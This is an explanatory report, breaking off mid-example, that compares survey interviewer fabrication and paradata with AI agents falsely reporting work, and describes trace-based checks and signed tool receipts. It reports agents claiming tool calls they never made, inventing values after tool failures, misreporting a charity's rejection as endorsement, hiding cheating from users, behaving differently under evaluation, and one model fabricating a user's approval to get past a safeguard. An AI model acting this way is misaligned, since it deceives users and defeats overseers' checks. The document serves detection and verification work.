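# Using process paradata to verify that an AI agent did the work it claims

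## Fabricated interviews, paradata and agent traces

Paradata are data about how other data were produced. In a survey, they include when an interview began, which keys the interviewer pressed, how many times an address was visited and where the interviewer's laptop was. Survey organisations use them, among other things, to find interviewers who make up interviews. AI agents are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks by operating other software. They leave a similar record of their work, and they too sometimes report work they didn't do. Researchers have rarely tested the survey techniques directly on agents, so the case for doing so rests mostly on inference.

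Survey organisations and users of AI agents both rely on reports of work they cannot watch. A survey organisation sends an interviewer to a list of addresses and gets back completed questionnaires. A user asks an AI agent about recent emails and is told that Alice sent three about the deadline. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) identifies three things the user takes on trust in this example: that the agent called the email service, that the service returned three messages, and that the messages concern the deadline. Any one of these can be false while the others hold, and the user cannot see directly whether the agent called anything.

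### Forms of fabrication

Interviewers identify respondents, ask questions, record answers and often handle complex social interactions (Dillon, Karlan and Udry, 2026, *Bounding Interviewer Effects*). In face-to-face surveys they may also list the addresses in an area, work out who in a household is eligible and talk reluctant people into taking part. They do nearly all of this out of their supervisors' sight.

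Fabrication means inventing a result instead of doing the work that should have produced it. Survey researchers more often use the wider term "falsification", which covers any deliberate, unreported departure from instructions that could affect the data. DeMatteis, Young and colleagues (2020) point out in *Falsification in Surveys*, a task force report for two American professional associations, that intent is hard to prove. If a later check finds an adult missing from a household list, the interviewer may have left the person off to save work or failed to ask, or the respondent may have forgotten. The same omission across many of one interviewer's households is much more suspicious.

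The most blatant form is complete fabrication, known as curbstoning, in which the interviewer contacts nobody and fills in the whole questionnaire. DeMatteis and colleagues describe a small survey on land reform in a former Soviet country, where five interviewers were supposed to visit about 200 households in four villages. The project directors became suspicious because the first paper questionnaires came back without dirt or creases. Two were duplicates, which was very unlikely given that the form asked for income amounts from several sources. The directors then revisited a tenth of the households with clean forms, and none reported an interview.

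In partial fabrication, the interviewer does some of the required steps and invents the rest. A calculating interviewer would ask for easily verified facts, such as age and sex, and make up the answers to the long batteries of questions. Dahlhamer and colleagues found something similar in a large national health survey. In a few interviews, the interviewer had a real conversation with the household, typed basic facts about it into a notes field, and later completed the questionnaire alone. Another case comes from the Cape Area Panel Study in South Africa, which included a finger-prick test for HIV. One interviewer returned a positive result for every respondent, and the laboratory found that the blood samples all came from the same source.

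Interviewers can also shorten an interview by miscoding a filter question, one whose answer decides whether follow-up questions appear. Schwanhäuser's dissertation, *Detecting Interviewer Falsification in Surveys* (2024), describes two interviewers on the German Job Vacancy Survey who did this with the question on how many vacancies a firm had, which distorted a key statistic of the survey.

Interviewers also fabricate interviews by copying existing ones. In the Kuwaiti part of the Arab Barometer, a survey of Arab countries, 122 of one interviewer's 123 interviews matched another record on at least 80 per cent of answers. The interviewer had copied interviews and changed every tenth response to avoid notice.

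Finally, an interviewer may conduct a real interview with the wrong person. Koch compared the 1994 German General Social Survey with the population registers from which it had drawn its sample, and found that the respondent's age or sex did not match the register in 196 of 3,505 interviews. After postcards, calls and visits, Koch could not confirm 45 of these interviews. In another 51, the interviewer had spoken to someone other than the selected person, and 31 more contained false entries on particular questions.

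Some interviewers skip the interview by recording that none was possible. In a US Census Bureau study from 1982 to 1985, 72 per cent of the 140 confirmed cases of falsification were completely fabricated interviews, but in 17 per cent the interviewer had coded an occupied home as vacant.

There is no sharp line between these forms, because an interviewer decides at each address, and sometimes at each question, whether to follow the procedure. One interviewer may fake a single interview to meet a deadline, while another may fake one tedious block of questions in every interview.

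### How often it happens, and why

Schwanhäuser's overview table lists about two dozen reported cases of fabrication or related misconduct in face-to-face surveys. Most of the rates lie between less than 1 and 10 per cent. The rate in the US Current Population Survey was 0.09 per cent of interviews in 2004 to 2006. The outliers include 14 per cent in a field experiment in the Niger Delta, 16.4 to 28 per cent in the German Job Vacancy Survey, around 30 per cent in a Venezuelan survey, and probably every interview in the land reform survey with the clean questionnaires. Some entries count interviewers and others count interviews, and many mix several forms of misconduct, so the rates are not directly comparable. Surveys with very high rates tended to employ few interviewers and to set no limit on how many interviews each could do.

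These rates cover only detected misconduct. Nobody knows how many cases went unnoticed, and some survey projects do not document the ones they find. A low rate may therefore mean honest interviewers or weak checks. Even a few fabricated interviews can do harm. Schräpler and Wagner found that invented interviews making up only 0.6 to 4.7 per cent of the data were enough to produce misleading regression results, because the fabricators could imitate averages but not the relationships among many variables.

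Leo Crespi, who in 1945 was the first to discuss interviewer "cheating" openly, blamed much of it on the questionnaire. Long, repetitive, difficult or antagonistic questions could make fabrication seem like the only practical option. Later researchers also blamed hard-to-reach respondents, dangerous neighbourhoods, heavy workloads and poor pay. In two large American surveys, fabrication was significantly more common in cities than in rural areas.

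Economists describe these pressures as a principal-agent problem, where "agent" means anyone hired to do a job, not an AI. The principal, here the survey organisation, wants accurate data. The interviewer wants to earn money without spending more time and effort than necessary. Since the organisation cannot fully observe the fieldwork, the interviewer can weigh the time saved and the fee earned by inventing an interview against the chance and consequences of getting caught. On this view, the organisation can change three things: the burden of the job, the pay scheme and the probability of detection, which paradata help to raise.

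Pay per completed interview is often suspected of encouraging fabrication, but the evidence is mixed. Kreuter and colleagues found no difference between telephone interviewers on piece rates and those on hourly pay in how they handled filter questions. Josten and Trappmann found that German face-to-face interviewers on piece rates recorded fewer names in questions about the respondent's social network than telephone interviewers on hourly pay did, but the two groups also differed in how closely they were supervised and in the kind of interview they conducted. Landrock randomly assigned pay schemes in a laboratory and asked interviewers to conduct some interviews and invent others. The pay scheme had no effect on the real interviews but did affect how varied the answers were in the invented ones. Because the interviewers were asked to fabricate, the experiment cannot show whether piece rates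 tempt people to start. One practitioner writing on a World Bank blog prefers a fixed wage above the market rate, with close supervision, but says it is not clear which approach is best.

### From paper forms to paradata

The directors of the land reform survey caught their interviewers by first noticing how clean the paper was, which was evidence about the interviewing process, and only then comparing the answers. For most of the twentieth century, survey organisations had little evidence of this kind apart from interviewers' own notes on their visits. They relied heavily on supervision and on re-interviews, in which someone contacts a respondent again to confirm that the interview took place.

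Computer-assisted interviewing changed that, because software that displays questions and stores answers can also log what the interviewer does. Jeavons recounts in *Paradata* that in the 1990s the survey methodologist Mick Couper began to analyse the details of interviewers' keystrokes in the log files of one such package, Surveycraft. Couper introduced the word "paradata" to the field in 1998. Nicolaas (2011) writes in *Survey Paradata* that the word at first meant only process data that a computer generates automatically. The standard example was the "audit trail" of Blaise, another interviewing program. An audit trail can show when the interviewer entered and left each field of the questionnaire, when they opened the help text and, in some systems, every key they pressed. Survey staff also call these records keystroke files or trace files.

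The term has since widened to include records of contact attempts, audio recordings, GPS positions and characteristics of the interviewers. The University of Michigan's glossary entry *Paradata* separates process paradata, such as timestamps and keystrokes, from observations, such as an interviewer's notes on the neighbourhood. The difference matters for catching fabrication because a person who invents an interview can also invent the notes, but the laptop records timestamps whether or not the interview is real.

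Paradata describe how an interview was conducted, as distinct from the answers it collected. If a respondent gives her age as 43, the answer is "43". The paradata show that the interviewer opened the age question at 14:02:11, typed 34, deleted it and typed 43. Nicolaas counts answers as paradata only when the questions are about the interview itself, such as whether the respondent consulted any documents. The distinction is useful because an invented answer can be plausible, but the process of recording a real one is harder to imitate, particularly for someone who does not know what the software records.

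### Agents, traces and reports

The model underlying an AI agent only reads and writes text, in units called tokens, each usually a word or part of one. To take an action such as running code, opening a web page or writing a file, it writes a tool call, which is a request for outside software to do it. The harness, the software around the model, executes the request and returns the result as text, which the model reads before it writes its next step. This repeats until the model writes a final message.

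The execution trace records the agent's messages, tool calls and results in time order, with timestamps and token counts. Developers already rely on traces for testing. Workshop notes from the conference AI Engineer (2026) describe them as nested execution logs, in which the record of one agent turn contains the records of its model and tool calls. The report is the agent's own statement of what it did. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses a flight-booking agent to illustrate how the report can differ from the outcome. The agent may finish by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

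A short invented trace shows the parts. A user asked an agent to look up the closing times of three museums on their websites.

| Time | Entry | Content | Tokens written by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:07 | Task | Find the closing times of museums A, B and C on their own websites | – |
| 14:02:11 | Tool call | Open the website of museum A | 38 |
| 14:02:13 | Result | Page text, including "open until 18:00" | – |
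| 14:02:16 | Tool call | Open the website of museum B | 37 |
| 14:02:46 | Result | Error: no response after 30 seconds | – |
| 14:02:51 | Report | "I checked all three websites. A closes at 18:00, B and C at 17:00." | 24 |

The trace shows that museum B's site never loaded and that the agent never tried museum C. A reader could not tell this from the report alone, since 17:00 is a believable closing time. An honest report would have given the time for A and stated that the other two were missing, much as an honest interviewer records that nobody was home. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that a later step can recover when an agent says that data are unavailable, but not when it silently invents them.

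Paradata such as a keystroke file show how an interviewer filled in the form but usually not what the respondent said. An agent's execution trace is more useful in this respect because it records both the timing and what each tool returned, so it resembles a keystroke file together with a full recording of the interview.

Interviewers' motives for fabricating apply less well to agents, which earn no fee per task and don't have to go door to door in the cold. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents asserted a missing value or invented a reason for withholding it in 10 to 25 per cent of cases, depending on the prompt. It traces most of these cases to failures that were not indicated anywhere in the model's input. Agents that received a clear error reported it honestly. If that holds more widely, better error messages may prevent some fabrication by agents, as better pay and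 shorter questionnaires are supposed to do with interviewers. The principal-agent account still applies to agents in that the person paying for the work cannot see it.

Researchers have described several kinds of agent misreporting that closely match those in surveys. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) classes a run as fabricated if the agent obtained no tool output but its final answer asserts an action or result that could only have come from a tool. Refusals and statements of intent do not count. Fabrication in this sense is essentially curbstoning. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a literature review, uses "execution hallucinations" for claims to have completed stages of a task that the agent never carried out, which corresponds to partial fabrication. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of agents on business software, lists claiming an action that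 does not appear in the trace and claiming success against the evidence as separate errors.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes partial fabrication in more detail. An agent booking flights clicked through a website without taking the snapshots it needed to see the resulting pages, but described the pages anyway. It then created two real calendar events with a reservation number and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking was complete, although it had never verified a confirmation. In another run, an agent sent an email that referred to an attached handbook, but the tool call included no attachment.

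The counterparts below for miscoded filters, duplicates and wrong respondents are inferences from how agents work. The match for the home falsely reported as vacant is looser than those for complete and partial fabrication, because those agents had encountered a real tool failure, whereas the interviewers had found the house occupied.

| What the interviewer does | Counterpart in an agent's run | Basis for the counterpart |
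|---|---|---|
| Complete fabrication: contacts nobody and fills in the questionnaire | Obtains no tool output and states a result as if a tool had returned it | Observed: *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* |
| Partial fabrication: asks some questions and invents the other answers | Carries out some steps and claims the rest, or describes pages it never viewed | Observed: *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* |
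| Miscodes a filter question so that follow-up questions disappear | Marks an early check as passed or not applicable so that later steps fall away | Inferred |
| Duplicates an earlier interview, perhaps with a few changes | Presents output from an earlier step or run as the result of a new one | Inferred |
| Interviews the wrong person | Reads a different file, page or dataset from the one requested and reports it as the right one | Inferred |
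| Codes an occupied home as vacant | Invents a reason why it cannot supply a value | Observed, as a loose match: *Fabrication After Tool Failure* |

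## How AI agents report work they did not do

An agent's report can be false in four ways. The agent may never have called a tool, or it may have called one that failed and reported success anyway. It may have misreported a valid result, or it may have done some of the steps and invented the rest. A user who sees only the report cannot tell these cases apart, and a check on the trace that catches one can miss the others.

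### What a check has to catch

The best-known example of an agent claiming work without calling a tool is a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published by the research lab Transluce in April 2025, examined more than 1,000 conversations that people and automated investigators held with it. The model could not run code in these conversations but often claimed that it had. In 71 transcripts it claimed to have run the code on a laptop, which it did not have. When users pointed out mistakes in the supposed output, it tended to invent further details, such as having miscopied the numbers. The investigators were looking for this behaviour, so the 71 transcripts do not show how often ordinary users encountered it. OpenAI has long since replaced the model.

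*Qwen3 Fabricates Tool Results and Ignores Safety Contracts*, a small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, compared such claims with the log of tool calls. It tested five models on questions such as the current weather in Tokyo, with and without a search tool, and looked for phrases like "I searched" that had no matching call. The rate of false claims ran from 0 to 16.7 per cent. Without any tools, Qwen3 still gave Apple's current share price as $193.67. Each condition had only 6 to 14 trials, however, so a rate of 16.7 per cent can mean one false claim in six. The post concludes that Qwen3 failed and the Llama models passed, yet one of the Llama models had the same rate of false claims as Qwen3. The experiment shows that the behaviour occurs, but it is much too small to rank the models.

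A false report is easiest to expose when the trace contains no call of the kind the agent claims. It is harder to expose when the agent made the call but the call failed. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* gives the example of an agent that queries a banking tool for an account balance. The tool returns the status "ok" and a string of gibberish where the number should be, and the agent tells the user that the balance is $4,182.30. A check that only looked for a call to the banking tool would pass this report, so the check must also examine the tool's output.

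An agent may misreport what a real result means. In the AI Village, a long-running project that gives AI agents their own computers, internet access and a group chat, Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool to help people find benefits they were eligible for. It and several other Claude models then emailed charities to promote the tool. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that only one charity, Heifer International, answered, and that both of its replies were explicit rejections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. The claim spread and grew among the agents until Claude Opus 4.1, which had itself received a rejection, told other organisations that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. The trace contains a real email from the charity, so a check has to compare the email's meaning with the claim.

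Over two weeks the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained false statements. Some promoted a puzzle game with made-up player counts and testimonials from teachers who did not exist. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses too.

Partial fabrication leaves the most reassuring trace because much of the recorded work is real. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, describes agents that read data from an app, changed nothing and then claimed to have completed the task. In another example, an airline's agent tells a customer that it has updated the reservation and refunded $686, but the airline's database has no record of this. To catch such an agent, a verifier must know which steps the task required and check the trace for missing ones.

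Checking the final outcome would catch the missing refund, but not an agent that reached the right outcome improperly. Advani cites Cao and colleagues, who found procedural violations, such as skipped policy checks and invented communications, in 27 to 78 per cent of runs that a customer-service benchmark had scored as successes.

### How often it happens

Recent figures come from benchmarks and from system cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of a new model. Two cards from September 2026 are especially relevant: Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The rates in these cards differ greatly from those in the benchmarks, mainly because the researchers counted different things and divided by different totals.

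| Source | What counted as a false report | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, customer-service agents | The closing message claims an action that did not take place | 1,730 failed runs | 35.6% |
| Advani, coding agents | The agent records "success" although the task's tests failed | 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status | 75.8% |
| *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, main prompt | The agent states a value the tool did not supply, or gives a false reason for withholding it | 688 tasks in which the tool returned nothing usable | 14.1% |
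| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | The final report clearly contradicts what the model did | Training episodes in environments shared with older models | 0.18% |
| OpenAI, Astra, tested by Apollo Research | The agent falsifies data labels | 10,000 runs of one simulated task | 0.17% |

Advani's rates are shares of failed runs, since an agent that has done the task cannot falsely claim to have done it. False claims of success made up 6.2 per cent of all 9,876 customer-service runs. This lower figure is more useful to someone who receives a mixed batch of reports, while the share of failed runs is more useful to someone who already knows that a task failed. The rate ranged from 13 to 79 per cent of failures, depending on the model. The figure for coding agents leaves out 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without recording any status. It also comes from older models, such as GPT-4o, so it is probably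 a poor guide to current agents.

The rate of false claims also varied with the task. Agents falsely claimed success in 45 per cent of failed airline tasks and 47 per cent of failed shop tasks, but in only 3 per cent of failed telephone-company tasks, where the simulated customer could independently verify what had happened. That would fit the economists' view that survey interviewers fabricate less when someone is likely to notice. But telephone support was the only setting in the study where the customer could check, and it may have differed in other ways.

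Anthropic's figure comes from an automated classifier that screened training episodes for what the company calls lying about its own work. The classifier flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rate is probably higher. In the same environments, it flagged 0.59 per cent of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.46 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two oldest models in the comparison, and between 0.16 and 0.30 per cent for more recent ones. A separate audit put each model through about 4,100 simulated investigations and scored it for "false completion claims", meaning claims that a task is complete, successful or verified when it is not. Mythos 5.1 did better than earlier models here too, but the result is an average severity score, not a percentage of tasks.

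OpenAI tested for "coding deception", which covers false reports of completed actions, tool access, verification or work still running in the background. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, misled users four times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose tasks likely to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions its products use to discourage it, so the comparison between models is more informative than either model's rate. The company also replayed 54,218 past coding tasks by its own staff. Astra was flagged for low-severity misconduct on 13.62 per cent of them, against 19.46 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Overclaiming success is a typical reason for such a flag, but there are many others, and the share due to false reports is unknown.

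Measured rates of dishonesty depend heavily on the test, even for the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lied about its work in 0.46 per cent of training episodes, according to Anthropic's classifier. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's guide to an earlier Anthropic system card, reports a 65.2 per cent rate of dishonest summaries of coding work for the same model, compared with 4.6 per cent for Fable 5. *Section 4a*, an online summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports dishonest behaviour in under 0.0002 per cent of monitored completions in internal use. In one example, an agent faked a dry run while posting to GitHub, a site for sharing code. A completion is a single output from the model, and a long task can involve hundreds, so a rate per completion will look far smaller than a rate per task.

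Models also increasingly recognise most of these tests as tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6 per cent of samples at the highest reasoning setting. It concluded that the low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) makes a similar complaint about Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. In 43 per cent of that model's audit transcripts, awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice, and Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. An agent may well report more honestly when it suspects someone is checking, in which case the audits understate the problem.

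### Why it happens

One explanation is that training rewards a convincing report. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader accepts a false claim of success, the claim scores as high as real work, while an honest admission of failure may score nothing. Transluce suggested a version of this explanation for o3, that rewarding only correct answers encourages a model to guess because a guess is sometimes right.

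Anthropic found a comparable problem in its own training, involving passwords rather than reports. A small fraction of tasks gave the model a login screen but no password and rewarded it for guessing one. When Anthropic built new tests with the same obstacle, Mythos 5.1 tried to guess the password every time. The company then audited all its computer-use environments and found that about half encouraged such shortcuts or made them possible. This is decent evidence that rewarded shortcuts carry over to new tasks, but earlier Claude models also guessed every time, so the test cannot isolate the effect of one training run. It also does not directly show that false reports arise in the same way. In a large family of coding environments, cheating earned Mythos 5.1 a reward in only about 0.06 per cent of episodes.

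Impossible tasks may also lead agents to report work they did not do. *System card* (Taucher, 2025), a thread on a forum for users of the proof software Lean, quotes an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4. The model was asked to prove a theorem and worked out in its private reasoning that the theorem was false. It then gave a plausible-looking proof without mentioning the problem.

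An impossible task does not seem to be enough on its own to make an agent answer dishonestly. Every task in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* was impossible, because the tool returned the same useless result however often the agent tried, but almost all the dishonest answers came from failures that the tool did not signal. The main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave dishonest responses 45.3 per cent of the time when the tool returned "ok" with the value blacked out, 23.3 per cent when the value was corrupted, and 3.5 per cent when the tool's output was cut off before the value. The model was apparently dishonest most often when something appeared where the answer should have been.

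The agents' instructions also affected the fabrication rate. None of the nine agent frameworks the study audited included instructions for the model on what to do when a tool failed. The rate was highest, at 24.67 per cent, with CrewAI's prompt, which most strongly required a final answer, although that test used a somewhat different procedure. When the researchers added one sentence to their own prompt requiring the agent to declare the retrieval "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, the rate fell from 14.1 to 0.87 per cent. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks with a fixed tool failure and likewise found that they made far fewer unsupported claims when given a policy on the evidence a claim requires, while still giving useful responses at a high rate. Some fabrication therefore comes from agents that could have reported the failure but were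 not told to.

Missing tools can have a similar effect. Qwen3 invented the share price after considering whether it had the stock-price tool it needed and wrongly concluding that it did. Transluce suggested that pretending to run code may have improved o3's accuracy on some training tasks, and that o3 then kept doing it where it made no sense. OpenAI tests for this by giving a model a question that calls for a web search while the search tool is unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as Astra did, which suggests that developers can train much of the behaviour away.

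An agent may also lose track of what it has done. Transluce pointed out that o3 could not see its reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, so when a user asked how it had reached an answer, it no longer had access to that reasoning. In the AI Village, o3 often filled gaps with made-up placeholder data. Tekofsky suspects that when the system later compressed o3's notes, it kept the data but dropped the fact that o3 had made them up. This is a guess from watching the agents, but it would explain how an agent can unintentionally give a false report by repeating its own notes.

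### Whether the agent intends to deceive

Some agents come close to lying in the ordinary sense, which is stating something one believes to be false in order to make someone else believe it. Claude Opus 4 presented the proof of its theorem after concluding that the theorem was false. According to Forkast, a news site, the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol often left cheating out of its summaries for users, while describing the same strategies as cheating in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

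The falsified data labels in OpenAI's card are also hard to attribute to carelessness. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, and Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt described the harm that inaccurate data would do. At the original rate, about 34 of those runs would have contained falsified labels, but none did. The warning might have just made the model more careful, but in some follow-up conversations the model also repeated its false claims to a human or withheld a correction.

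Other cases look more like confusion. Judging by its reasoning, Qwen3 appears to have misunderstood its situation. Tekofsky reports that the AI Village had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each and found none that stated an intention to lie and then lied. Claude Opus 4.1 kept the charity's rejection and the claim that the charity supported it in the same memory file, apparently without noticing the contradiction. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented user numbers for the puzzle game, its reasoning mentioned only that such figures would "demonstrate relevance".

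The absence of a stated intention proves little. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it wrote there. Anthropic examined its model's internal activity as well as its text and reported signs of "knowing fabrication".

If an agent claims to have run the tests and the trace contains no test run, the claim is false, but the trace may not show whether the agent lied or lost track. Either way, someone still has to run the tests. Survey organisations face the same uncertainty when an interviewer leaves an adult off a household list, since the omission could be deliberate or a mistake.

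An agent's intent affects how it will respond to being checked. A confused agent has no reason to tamper with the evidence, but one determined to finish its task might. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude Fable 5.1 was trying to delete a running job to free computing power for an experiment. A safeguard required the user's explicit approval, so the model made up a quotation from the user granting it. A check that only looked for an approval would have found one. Exposing the fabrication required a record of the user's messages that the model had not written.

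## Who writes the record

Survey organisations also need records that the person under suspicion did not write, and not all paradata qualify. The interviewing software generates the timestamps, but interviewers type the notes about who was home and what those people said.

### Timestamps and contact notes

Interviewers keep a call record of the date, time and outcome of each attempt to reach a household. They can invent a record with a little typing, so the University of Michigan's definition of interviewer falsification covers fictitious contact attempts as well as fictitious answers.

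An interviewer who fakes an interview still has to open the questionnaire, and the software logs how long each screen stays open. To leave believable timestamps, the interviewer must sit with the laptop for about as long as a real interview would take, which uses up much of the time cheating was meant to save.

Many paradata fall between these two. Wagner, Olson and Edgar (2017), in *Assessing Potential Errors in Level-of-Effort Paradata using GPS Data*, studied a large American survey on family life. Its software filled in the date and time of each call record, but interviewers could edit both for the latest attempt, and they entered the outcome themselves. In small surveys of these interviewers, 47 per cent said they had at some point recorded the wrong day, and 55 per cent had filed a record under the wrong address. If they walked past a home and judged that nobody was in, 88 per cent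 would not record it, although their training told them to.

The interviewers also carried phones that logged their position every minute. On the 101 working days the researchers examined, they passed homes that still needed a result 2,825 times, and 79 per cent of these passes had no call record. Many didn't need one, since an interviewer driving past at speed cannot tell whether anyone is home. But even on routes travelled at walking pace, about 65 per cent of passes had no record.

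The comparison also showed that 327 call records, 36 per cent of the total, had no matching GPS route. Some may describe visits that never happened and others may reflect a lost signal or a wrong date, but the data are not enough to tell which. The GPS record is independent of the worker, but it can still be inaccurate. Only about a fifth of the position readings with a precision score counted as good.

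The record can also be missing. The interviewers had to start the GPS app themselves, and only 101 of the 179 days sampled had a GPS file. The *Data Falsification Task Force Report* (American Association for Public Opinion Research, 2022) distinguishes positions that the interviewer captures from those that software captures passively. Passive capture is better for catching fabrication, because a worker who can switch a record off has some control over it even if they can't edit it.

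Errors also seem to be more common where nobody else was present. Bates, Dahlhamer and colleagues compared automatic timestamps with the times interviewers entered in *Assessing Contact History Data Quality and Consistency Across Several Federal Surveys*. According to Wagner and colleagues, the comparison showed that interviewers who had reached no one were more likely to fill in the record at a time other than the contact attempt.

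### Three levels of record in an agent's trace

An agent's trace likewise contains text written by the model and a log written by the harness. The outside service keeps a third record, which is usually not part of the trace.

| Record | Who writes it | Survey counterpart | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's text: reasoning, summaries, the final report | The model | Contact notes | The model can write anything |
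| Harness log: executed calls, their results and times | The software that executes the calls | Keystroke file with timestamps | Whoever runs the harness can edit it, and some "results" are themselves a model's text |
| Service record: a mail provider's list of sent messages, a bank's ledger | The outside service | The laboratory's analysis of the blood samples | The service may be mistaken or dishonest, or may refuse access |

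In the museum example, the model wrote the claim that it had checked all three websites. The harness wrote the entry showing that museum B's site did not respond. Museum C's web server would have its own record of visitors, which would show no visit from the agent.

The most detailed record is often not the most independent one. Web surveys involve a similar trade-off. Kunz (2020) explains that most survey software records activity on the server by default, while a program running on the respondent's device can capture much more of what happens within each page. Similarly, a harness log covers every step of an agent's run, while a mail provider has records only of the requests that reached it.

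*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on tracing what agents do and what evidence supports their claims. It represents a run as a graph, called "execution provenance", of how documents, tool calls, claims and other items relate. A link in the graph is "instrumented" if the harness recorded it, "declared" if the agent asserted it, and "inferred" if a person or another model worked it out afterwards. The harness can record that a search returned a certain page, but even with a good log, someone has to declare or infer that the page supports the agent's conclusion.

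They rate declared links as the weakest, including links from the model's stated reasoning. A model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored note it never mentions. On this view, a chain of thought belongs with the contact notes, even though it appears in the trace and seems to show how the model did the work.

Wang and colleagues also ask whether a record is protected against later changes. They found no such protection in the published descriptions of the tracing systems they reviewed. An ordinary log is good enough for developers debugging their own agents. It is much weaker evidence for a customer who has paid someone else to run an agent, because the seller can edit the log before handing it over.

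### When the levels are mixed

A trace is most misleading when the model's text looks like a record from the harness. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* shows how a harness can cause this. The models it tested had to write an "Action" line to request a tool and a "Final Answer" line to finish. The harness let a model keep writing after its action. If a response contained both lines, the harness accepted the answer and ended the run without executing the action. In one set of runs, the commercial models finished 469 times without any tool call being executed, and in 462 of these the model had written both lines in the same response.

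Such a trace might show a request for the weather in Mumbai followed by a temperature, even though the harness never carried out the request and the model made up the temperature. A search of the text for "Action" would still count this as a tool call. The interface made a large difference. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, made tool calls in 61 per cent of runs with this harness but in 93.5 per cent with an interface designed for tool calls.

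Checks based only on the answer do badly here. The study's simple text-matching score passed 63.4 per cent of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers, while a validator that compared the answers with the executed calls and their true results passed 5.6 per cent. Three human annotators, who had only a description of each task to judge by, also accepted by majority eight answers from agents that had executed no tool.

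*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of models that diagnose faults in cloud computing systems, describes cases in which a model writes that it cannot call a tool, assumes what the tool would return, and later treats the assumption as an observed fact. The study's annotators were to accept a tool result as real only if it appeared under an explicit tool-message header. This rule is sound as long as only the harness can produce the header. A model could imitate the header in a plain text log, so it would be safer for the harness to record the author of each entry in a separate field that the model cannot write to.

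Delegation causes a subtler problem. Suppose an agent asks a sub-agent to run a program's tests, and the sub-agent replies that all 40 passed. Many harnesses would log this reply as the result of a tool call, in the same format as a file or a web page. The log correctly records that the reply arrived, but the reply is still a model's text, so a checker needs the log of the sub-agent's own calls to verify it. The claim that Heifer had "validated" the benefits tool spread through the AI Village in much this way, with each agent receiving it as a message from another.

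An agent can also put its own unverified claim into the log through a file. If it writes "all tests passed" into a results file and opens the file an hour later, the log will contain a real call that returned those words, even if it never ran the tests. Similarly, an automatic timestamp on an interviewer's invented contact note shows when the note was made but doesn't verify what it says.

### How signed receipts work

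A receipt is a signed record of a single tool call, which a checker can compare with the agent's claims. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* describes a system called NabaOS, in which the harness executes each call and then creates a receipt for it. The receipt contains:

- an ID, the tool's name, the time and the duration
- a hash of the input and a hash of the raw output
- the number of results and some key facts from the output, such as an email's sender

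A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and changing even one character of the data gives a different fingerprint. The harness then computes a signature from some of these fields and a secret key:

signature = HMAC-SHA256(ID | tool name | input hash | output hash | timestamp, secret key)

HMAC is a standard way of combining a message with a secret key to produce a code. Anyone who has the key can recompute the code and confirm that the message is unchanged. Nobody without the key can feasibly produce the right code for a new or altered message. In NabaOS, only the harness holds the key. The model sees the tool's output and the receipt's ID but not the key, so it can make up an ID but not a receipt that will pass the check.

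The paper says that changing the number of results would invalidate the signature, but the signed fields it lists include neither that number nor the key facts. As specified, the design would let someone with access to the stored receipts change the number of results from three to five without invalidating the signature. A checker could catch this by recounting from the raw output, whose hash is signed, but signing every field would be simpler. The omission matters little for ordinary fabrication, since the model has no access to the stored receipts.

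The harness instructs the model to tag each factual claim with its basis and a receipt ID. The categories of basis come from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classified sources of knowledge. For a claim tagged as coming directly from a tool, the checker finds the receipt, verifies its signature and compares its numbers and facts with the claim. For a claim that nothing was found, it confirms that the receipt shows zero results. For an inference, it confirms only that the facts behind it exist. For an outside source, it confirms that the agent fetched the source. It labels any claim without evidence as "ungrounded".

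Here is an invented example. A user asks whether Alice has written this week and whether Friday is free. The harness makes two calls and stores two receipts:

- R1: email search for messages from Alice, 3 results
- R2: calendar search for Friday, 2 results

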